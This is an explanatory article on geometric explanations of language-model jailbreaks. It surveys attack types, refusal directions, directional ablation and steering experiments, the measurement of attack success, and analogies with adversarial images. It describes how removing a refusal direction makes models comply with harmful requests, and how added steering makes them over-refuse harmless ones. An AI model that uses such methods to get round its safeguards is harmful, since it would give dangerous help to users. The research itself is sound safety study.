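# Geometric explanations of jailbreaks in language models

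## What a geometric account of a jailbreak claims

A jailbreak is an input to a safety-trained language model, or a change to the model itself, that makes it comply with a request it would normally refuse. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that its behaviour depends on. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and an attack as a movement of that point. According to geometric explanations, successful attacks move these points in directions that researchers can identify, and this movement causes the model to answer instead of refusing.

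### Safety training and the ways around it

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and at that stage it will continue almost anything. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that it follows harmless instructions and refuses harmful ones. This works well on plainly worded requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that three open models, Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B, refused 100%, 96% and 98% of a standard set of harmful instructions. Models also mistakenly refuse some harmless requests. For instance, a question about how to kill the lights in a room is harmless but shares wording with harmful questions.

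The attacks that defeat this training fall into a few broad kinds. Role-play attacks give the model a persona that ignores safety guidelines, or place the request inside a story. Encoding attacks disguise the request as a cipher, a poem or code. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists examples of both kinds. Optimized suffixes are strings that a search procedure finds and the attacker appends to the request. They are unintelligible to a human reader, so *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) treats them as more in need of interpretation than handwritten jailbreaks. Many-turn attacks build up context over a conversation until the model produces something it would have refused at the start. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists these separately from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request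 until some version succeeds. Fine-tuning attacks train the refusals out of the model instead of changing the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that further training on benign data can weaken refusal too.

A geometric account of a jailbreak describes what the attack does inside the model. Jailbreaks can also be explained without geometry, for example by competing objectives in training or by safety training that generalizes less widely than the model's abilities.

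### Activations, directions and a small calculation

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. An attention step first adds information from that token and the ones before it, then a small network processes the vector and adds the result. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its vector there, and activation space is the space in which these vectors are points. Because attention carries information forward, the activation at the end of a prompt reflects the whole prompt. Chat software places a few marker tokens after the user's text, and much refusal research measures activations at those markers, just before the model begins its reply.

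Parameter space is a different space with far more dimensions. Each point in it is one complete setting of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. For Llama-3 8B, each point has about eight billion coordinates.

A direction in activation space is a vector of length 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the part of the activation that lies along that direction, and the dot product of the two gives the size of that part. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

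Suppose activations had only two entries, the direction *r* associated with refusal was (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request produced the activation (4, 3). The dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The activation has length 5, so its cosine similarity with *r* is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Suppose an attack then changes the activation to (4, −3). The dot product becomes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the activation no longer has a component along *r*. The activation has moved a distance of 6, made up of 4.8 along *r* and 3.6 at right angles to it, so a description that mentions only *r* leaves out a substantial part of the change.

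The cosine can also fall while the projection stays the same. The original activation had a component of 4.8 along *r* and 1.4 at right angles to it. If an attack raised the second component to 3.6 and left the first unchanged, the activation's length would grow from 5 to 6 and the cosine would drop from 0.96 to 0.8. Some jailbreak studies report projections and others report cosines, and a falling cosine by itself does not show that the component along the direction has shrunk.

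### Four claims that can come apart

The explanation that an attack works by moving the model's activations along a refusal direction combines at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Separation: the model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers differ along some direction, so that the projection onto that direction tells them apart.
2. Control: moving the activation along the direction changes behaviour. Adding the direction brings on refusal, and removing the component along it prevents refusal.
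3. Mechanism: attacks that work cause this movement, and they work because of it.
4. Prediction: the further an attack moves the activation, the more often it succeeds.

Separation is the easiest of these to establish. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the last marker token group mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. Mistakes are still possible, because a direction may track a request's vocabulary more than its meaning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, as detectors of harmful requests. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

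A direction that separates two classes well may still have no influence on what the model does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such readable signals as possibly epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the activations but do not affect the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), ordinary probes for a range of general concepts reached a median accuracy of 93.8%. Restricting the probes to directions with large effects on later layers lowered accuracy only to 90.4%, and made the probes much better at steering the model, which means changing its output when they are added to its activations. Much of what the ordinary probes had picked up was predictive but had little causal effect.

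*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions that best separated true from false statements steered weakly. In one model, Gemma, the difference in means (the average activation on one class minus the average on the other) hardly separated the classes, but steering along it still changed the model's behaviour. It scored 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of this work studied refusal, but it means that how well a direction separates classes can neither establish nor rule out that it controls refusal. The evidence of control over refusal comes from intervention, which Arditi and colleagues carried out with a single direction in each of 13 open chat models.

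Control does not establish mechanism, because a researcher with access to the activations may be able to switch refusal off along a direction that real attacks never touch. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a case close to this in *HARC*. They obtained harmful continuations by removing the refusal direction, so control held in the models they studied. They then took three types of successful jailbreak prompts and measured their projections onto the refusal direction and a separate harmfulness direction at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Persona prompts suppressed refusal and left harmfulness active. Prompts that hid the request in code suppressed both. But prompts from PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, suppressed harmfulness while the refusal direction stayed active. The paper's list of contributions describes successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction,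 but its plot does not support this for PAIR.

Evidence for mechanism also requires more than a before-and-after measurement. An attack changes many things in the activations at once, so a drop along the refusal direction could be a side effect of whatever change made the model comply. The natural test is to restore the missing component during the attack and see whether the model refuses again.

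A jailbreak can shift a prompt's activation in the way a geometric account claims, but the size of the shift may not predict how often the jailbreak succeeds. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) found that effective jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between a prompt's activation and a harmfulness direction, but the size of the drop did not predict how often each type of jailbreak succeeded. One possible explanation is that refusal switches off once the activation's component along that direction falls below some threshold, so an attack that pushes far past the threshold gains nothing over one that barely crosses it. An attack might also garble the request so badly that the model neither refuses nor gives a useful answer.

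The evidence for the prediction claim is stronger within a single kind of attack. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared optimized suffixes and found that those that pushed activations further from refusal tended to work on more prompts. Success also rose with the size of the shift perpendicular to the refusal direction, so distance along that direction did not fully explain which suffixes worked.

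### Movement in activations and movement in weights

A jailbreak prompt and a fine-tuning attack can produce the same harmful answer in different ways. The prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations that every later prompt produces. Geometrically, a jailbreak prompt moves a point in activation space, while a fine-tuning attack moves the model along a path in parameter space.

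Descriptions of a jailbreak in terms of weights and in terms of activations are connected, because weights affect behaviour only through activations. Arditi and colleagues showed that a certain edit to the weights is mathematically equivalent to removing the refusal direction from every activation while the model runs. Most fine-tuning has no such simple equivalent. A vector in parameter space has as many entries as the model has weights, while an activation vector has only as many as the residual stream has dimensions, so the cosine between them is undefined. A paper that reports a "safety direction" or a "safety subspace" therefore has to specify whether it lies in parameter space or activation space before anyone can compare it with another paper's.

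Changing a model's weights can also change the directions researchers are trying to measure. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tracked a safety direction from base models to two kinds of successor and found rotations of up to 35 degrees (a cosine of about 0.82). The base model's probe still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely altered the harmfulness signal in their activations. An account of fine-tuning attacks therefore has to explain how models stop refusing even though that signal remains.

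### Deciding when an attack has succeeded

The claims about control, mechanism and prediction all require counting how often the model complied. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. When an attack gets several attempts at a request, researchers commonly count the request as a success if the judge scores any of the replies as harmful (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). More attempts can therefore raise the success rate a great deal without any improvement in the attack. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, ninety attempts give a chance of about 60%.

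The cheapest way to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and count any reply without one as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 such phrases to check some 215,000 replies at no cost. This method misses jailbreaks in which the model apologizes and then complies, and it can count a refusal in unusual words as a jailbreak. A harm judge is a language model or trained classifier that assesses whether the reply gives harmful help.

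Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks by phrase count and by a harm judge on three open models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the phrase count but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) by the harm judge. Replies from one of the models, Vicuna, explain the gap. Of 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The harm judge sometimes gives the higher score. Persuasive rewording succeeded on Vicuna in 92% of cases by the phrase count and 100% by the harm judge.

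Pushing activations too hard in almost any direction may reduce a model to incoherent text. Such text contains no apologies or other refusal phrases, so counting those phrases would make it look as if the direction controls refusal. Matching phrases cannot show whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so Arditi and colleagues reported a separate safety score from a harm classifier.

Harm judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. One set had 330 replies with no explicit refusal, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. More than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge classified as successes in this set were failures according to the human labels. The most accurate judge, JADES, misclassified 3.9% of the set's failed jailbreaks as successes. It agreed with the human labels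 92.3% of the time on a second set, but JADES's developers had built that set.

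## What adversarial examples in image classifiers suggest

Geometric explanations of attacks on neural networks predate jailbreaks and began with adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The change is often too small for a person to notice, yet the classifier may assign the wrong label with high confidence. Each explanation describes how such a change moves an image across the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. Most use input space, where every pixel is a coordinate, rather than the activation space where researchers look for refusal directions.

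### Many small changes that add up

Early attempts to explain adversarial examples blamed overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by at most *e*. The most damaging change raises each coordinate that has a positive weight by *e* and lowers each coordinate that has a negative weight by *e*. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

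*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *e* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the mean absolute weight and *n* is the number of coordinates. With *e* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 1.0 in 1,000, although no coordinate has moved by more than 0.01. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel. With 1,000 weights all of size 0.1, the typical shift would be only about 0.03.

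Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether deep networks share this weakness by treating them as if they were linear. They computed the gradient of the training loss, which measures how the network's error responds to each pixel, and moved every pixel by *e* in the direction that increases the error. This single step is called the fast gradient sign method. When *e* was a quarter of the pixel range, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, though people could still read them.

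The linear account could also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. A simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. For a much less linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the score also grows with the number of dimensions, so the shift does not grow relative to it. They enlarged digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplied the number of dimensions by more than 50. The changes needed to fool a linear classifier still looked just as large to a person. They also built two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples.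 The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. Moving an image along the classifier's weights turned the black half grey and then white, which changes the image's true class. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

Later evidence casts doubt on the linear account's basic assumption that networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide input space into regions and behave linearly inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many such regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That may be too strong, because the network's response could still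 be nearly straight if neighbouring regions have similar slopes.

### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images fill only a thin part of input space. Training rewards a classifier for separating the classes within that part, so the boundary can run at almost any angle outside it. If the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data, a small change that moves an image out of that part can carry it across the boundary.

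They measured the tilt against a nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an input the label of whichever class average is closer. Its weight vector points along the difference between the class averages. A classifier can tilt far from this direction and lose almost no accuracy if it tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

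Tanay and Griffin tested a linear classifier on real digits, varying its regularization, a penalty that discourages it from fitting the training data too closely. With strong regularization, the weights lay about 4 degrees from the difference in means. With weak regularization, they tilted to about 83 degrees, and much smaller changes to the images fooled the classifier. It also made more errors on new digits than it did at the best setting. Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks have a similar origin, but they tested only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) made the related conjecture that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) removes the tilt.

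Refusal research also often starts from a difference in means. Boundary tilting suggests that this direction may differ from the one in which the smallest push changes a model's behaviour.

### Directions that many images and models share

If direction matters more than the exact starting point, one perturbation might change the labels of many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports such perturbations for six networks. The procedure went through a set of training images, added the smallest further change that altered each image's label, and trimmed the total whenever it exceeded a size limit. With a limit of 10 on a pixel scale that runs to about 250, a single perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. One computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels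 given by each of the other five networks.

A universal perturbation, a single vector added to every image, fooled the CaffeNet network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on 10%. To explain the difference, "Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images. These vectors, which are perpendicular to the nearby decision boundary, lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from the subspace's 100 leading dimensions fooled the network on 38% of new images, so the shared subspace explains part of the effect, but the choice of direction within it also matters. Several directions work for the same network, since the procedure produced multiple universal perturbations with cosines of no more than 0.1 between them.

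Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used subspaces to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. For each digit image, they looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which a change of fixed length fooled a source network. They found about 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the source network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. But for a pair of convolutional networks, the usual design for images, about 15 directions fooled the source and only about 2 of those transferred.

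Finding many perpendicular attack directions does not show that a network has many separate weaknesses, because they can all work by moving the input partly along the same gradient. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever its direction has a cosine of at least *a* with the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular directions that meet this condition is 1/*a*², rounded down, as long as the space has that many dimensions. If *a* is 0.15, the number is 44. The same caution applies to counting perpendicular directions that switch off refusal.

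An attacker may not need a source network. Tramèr and colleagues moved images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, a direction computed from the data alone. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

They also constructed a case in which transfer fails by altering two central pixels so that their signs matched in every 7 and differed in every 3. This gave a quadratic model a clue that a linear model could not use. Each model was fooled by small changes that did not fool the other. Transfer thus depends on what two models have learned in common, and a shared task does not guarantee transfer. Later support for low-dimensional attack subspaces is also partial. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 adversarial versions of individual images and found some evidence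 of such a subspace in the groups of attacks associated with robust training.

### Features that people do not use

While all of these accounts treat adversarial vulnerability as a defect in the classifier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Non-robust features are useful ones whose correlation an attacker can destroy or reverse. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them.

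To show that such features exist, they altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier gave it a new label, then used that label as the correct one. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary ones. When the new labels were random, accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

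Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little of that accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the altered images. Leakage cannot explain the result of their second version, in which every image of one class received the same new label. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%, so the classifiers must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real images. Adversarial examples also transferred more often to network designs that learned more from this second dataset, as expected if transfer comes from shared non-robust features.

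Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite some, built by another researcher, from which a model cannot learn anything general. People can also see some of the relevant patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels for two kinds of adversarial image at rates well above chance.

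### Interference between features

A newer explanation is closer to the geometry of refusal because it concerns activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works because few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they represented more features per dimension, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

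When features overlap, an attacker can activate one indirectly by activating others. Suppose a target feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 200 others. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, which is too little to matter, but activating all 200 by the same amount adds 1.0. The sum has the same form as in the linear account, with overlapping features in place of pixels. The resulting change would look like noise because the 200 features need not have anything else in common.

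Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount.

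In a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Activations from more robust versions of ResNet18 were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary along fewer dimensions, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a related case with toy models and public datasets.

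### Testing the analogy with jailbreaks

A jailbreak resembles an adversarial example if we treat refusing and answering as two classes. The attack then moves a prompt's activation across the boundary between them. How much of the research on image classifiers applies to jailbreaks depends on what an attacker can change and what counts as success.

An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but can only swap one token for another from a fixed vocabulary, which makes the vector that represents it jump. A text prompt therefore has no counterpart to the small change *e* in the linear calculation, although gradients can still suggest promising swaps. Being limited to whole-token swaps makes the search harder but doesn't make the model safe. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked malware detectors that used 1,000 yes-or-no features and were more than 94% accurate. Changing an average of fewer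 than 10 features cut accuracy to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a deep network.

Because language models take discrete tokens as input, an attacker can only reach activations that some string of tokens produces. This is one reason why a direction that controls refusal when researchers edit activations directly may play no part in real attacks.

Image researchers limit the size of a change so that the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their limit by the precision of digital images, which discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. Jailbreak research has no agreed limit on how much an attack may change a prompt. A suffix may be long, and a role-play prompt may replace everything around the request. The attack has to preserve the harmful purpose of the request, and checking that requires judging meaning instead of measuring distance. The lack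 of an agreed limit is most serious for the idea of a non-robust feature, because its definition depends on which changes are allowed.

Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for an adversarial image. A classifier fails when its label is wrong, but many of Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests were not refused and still got no help. A language model also generates its reply one token at a time, so it can begin to comply and then stop. An attacker who optimizes a suffix usually has to target a proxy for success, such as a reply that opens by agreeing.

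Finally, many jailbreaks make sense to human readers. Someone who sees a prompt that assigns the model a persona can tell what the prompt is meant to do, and the model may comply because it has learned to follow such instructions. Noise-like features and accidental overlaps add little to that explanation.

The analogy fits best for perturbed images given to multimodal models, which accept pictures along with text. Pixels are continuous, an attacker with access to the weights can follow the gradient, and it makes sense to limit the size of the perturbation. Unlike a classifier, though, the model still produces open-ended output, and the picture's correct label no longer matters, so the limit serves to hide the attack from a human viewer.

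Optimized suffixes look as meaningless as adversarial noise, and one suffix can work on many requests and sometimes on other language models. Boundary tilting may also explain why suffixes that cause more movement perpendicular to the refusal direction succeed more often. If the boundary is not at right angles to that direction, perpendicular movement can cross it too.

Requests in cipher or code fit the analogy with adversarial images less well. They are far from the plainly worded requests used in safety training, so they test how the model handles unfamiliar inputs more than how it responds to a small change. Among prompt-based attacks, personas, persuasive rewording and many-turn attacks fit worst, because they make large, readable changes to the context. Fine-tuning attacks fall outside the analogy because they move the boundary without changing the prompt.

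## Finding a refusal direction and testing it by intervention

To test whether a direction controls refusal, researchers usually use activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues (2023), who computed a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged over many pairs, which makes the vector depend less on the wording of any one prompt. Zou and colleagues (2023) contrasted harmful and harmless requests to find how models represent harmfulness. When they amplified that representation, models refused harmful requests more often, even under jailbreaks.

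Arditi and colleagues note that Panickssery and colleagues could change refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in longer replies. In their own experiments, Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal in free text using one direction per model.

### Choosing one direction from many candidates

The 13 chat models in these experiments came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They recorded the activations at the marker tokens that follow the instruction and computed the difference in means:

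*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

The length of *r* is the distance between the two averages. Each combination of layer and marker position has its own *r*, so a model with 32 layers and five markers has 160 candidates.

To choose among the candidates, Arditi and colleagues tested each one on another 32 instructions of each kind. Generating full replies would have taken a lot of compute, so they measured only the probability *p* that the reply would start with a typical refusal opening, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They converted *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is positive when *p* is above one half. They then picked the candidate whose removal lowered this score most on harmful instructions.

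Adding the candidate direction also had to raise the average score on harmless instructions above zero, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those instructions almost unchanged. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words that open a refusal.

The depth of the chosen directions ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. Llama-3 70B only just met the condition for inducing refusal. Adding its direction brought the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions to 0.126, or a probability of about 53%. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that their extraction method is probably not the best one.

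### Addition and ablation

Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen direction in two ways. Write *x* for an activation and *r̂* for *r* divided by its length. Activation addition replaces *x* with

*x* + *r*,

at every token but only in the layer that *r* came from. Directional ablation replaces *x* with

*x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*,

which removes the component along *r̂*. Ablation applies at every token and every layer, because later layers could otherwise write the component back.

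Suppose activations had three entries, with a mean of (3, 5, 1) on harmful instructions and (0, 1, 1) on harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding *r* to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean.

If one harmful request has the activation (2, 4, 7), its projection onto *r̂* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. Ablation subtracts 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.64, 3.52, 0) and leaves (−0.64, 0.48, 7).

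Ablation removes the activation's whole component along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged, so the result still differs from a typical harmless activation. Its projection is 0, while the harmless mean has a projection of 0.8. Its third entry is still 7, although both means have a 1 there.

Subtracting *r* can also prevent refusal, but it does more damage to harmless prompts than ablation does. The subtraction that moves the harmful mean onto the harmless one also moves the harmless mean from a projection of 0.8 to −4.2, far from where either class normally lies. Ablation moves the harmless mean by only 0.8.

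Arditi and colleagues saw the same contrast in Llama-3 8B. Ablation and subtraction each cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase to 1%. They then measured the altered model's prediction loss on replies that the original model had written to harmless instructions. The loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

### Effects on refusal and on other abilities

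Ablation sharply reduced refusals of 100 new harmful instructions across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a harm classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some replies therefore neither refused nor gave harmful content. One altered model explained that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat. Another gave what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb when asked how to make a bomb.

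After ablation, Llama-3 8B still repeated a refusal sentence when Arditi and colleagues asked it to, so ablation does not work by preventing the model from producing the words of a refusal.

Adding *r* made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, which it called potentially dangerous, and refused to list verbs in the present continuous, which it called illegal and unethical. These responses suggest that the direction may represent danger or harm as well as the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues do not settle what it represents.

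They also found the direction in four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse. Activations on harmful prompts had a high cosine similarity with the corresponding chat model's direction, and activations on harmless prompts had a low one. The direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in a model that refuses neither. Safety training seems to connect this existing direction to refusal instead of creating a new one.

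Performance on general benchmarks changed little. Arditi and colleagues tested models with the equivalent edit to their weights and found that, excluding one benchmark, the average drop was below 1%. Qwen 7B was an exception, as its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

The only consistent drop was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All 13 models scored lower, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer has to reject the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B denied that the government lies about this, while the altered model offered possible motives for a cover-up. So removing the direction also seems to make models less ready to contradict the user, which is a different behaviour from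 refusing a harmful request.

### The Llama-2 system prompt

Ablation worked much less well on Llama-2 when the model had its default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues scored replies to 159 harmful requests with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of attack tests. With the ablation, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without the system prompt and to 22.6% with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.

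The content of the default prompts doesn't seem to explain the difference between Llama-2 and Qwen. Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to Qwen 7B, the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 system prompts on both models. The success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% on Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). They suggest that Llama-2 may respond more to system prompts than other models do, but they do not establish why.

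Ablation sets the component along *r̂* to zero at every layer, with or without a system prompt. So if the failed attempts were mostly refusals, something else in Llama-2's activations must have produced them.

The prompt templates Arditi and colleagues list for their experiments contain no system prompt, so the 128 harmful instructions may never have activated whatever the system prompt adds. Extracting a new direction with the system prompt included would test this. Their claim that the direction is necessary for refusal is too strong for Llama-2 under its default system prompt.

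### Contrast sets that differ in more than harm

A difference in means includes everything that differs on average between two sets of prompts, including register, the style of language a prompt uses. Suppose every harmful prompt were a command and every harmless prompt a plain statement. In the three-number example, let harmful content add (3, 0, 0) to an activation and the command form add (0, 4, 0). The difference in means is again (3, 4, 0), but only the 3 comes from harmful content.

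| Kind of prompt | Activation | Projection onto *r̂* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless statement | (0, 1, 1) | 0.8 |
| Harmful statement | (3, 1, 1) | 2.6 |
| Harmless command | (0, 5, 1) | 4.0 |
| Harmful command | (3, 5, 1) | 5.8 |

A request for a cake recipe would score higher along a direction found this way than a description of a burglary would. Ablating the direction would also leave most of the harm signal in place, since (3, 0, 0) becomes (1.92, −1.44, 0), and its length falls only from 3 to 2.4.

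Matching the two sets removes the problem. If both contain only commands, the second entry cancels and the difference is (3, 0, 0). Researchers can also write each prompt in four versions, harmful and harmless, each as a command and as a statement, and measure how much harmfulness and phrasing each change the projection.

It is unclear how much register affects Arditi and colleagues' direction. Four of the five harmful examples they print are commands, as are four of the five harmless ones, so the contrast between commands and statements probably contributes little. But the harmful examples are mostly requests for guides, plans and tutorials, while the harmless ones are requests for short facts and language exercises. Choosing a direction by intervention excludes candidates that have no effect on refusal, but it could still select one that mixes refusal with style.

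Harm and refusal are harder to separate, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. *AdaSteer* (2025) compares harmful requests with benign ones, using only requests that the model answered. Since the model complied in both sets, the difference should reflect harm. But harmful requests that get past safety training are unusual and may share other features, such as the wording of an attack.

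### Random vectors and steering strength

If intervening along a direction reduces refusals, that is only weak evidence that the direction matters unless intervening along other directions doesn't have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues' main experiments compare each altered model with the unaltered one. Researchers also need to test random directions for comparison.

Ablation and addition need different controls. Llama-3 8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64 with any given activation. Ablating a random direction therefore removes a component less than 2% as long as the activation, which has almost no effect and makes the refusal direction look special by comparison. A fairer control for ablation would be another direction along which activations have a large component. For addition, a random vector of the same length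 as *r* is a suitable control because it moves the activation just as far.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a randomly chosen sparse autoencoder feature reduced refusal to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. The paper attributes the drop to general disruption of the model's behaviour, and a garbled reply would not count as a refusal.

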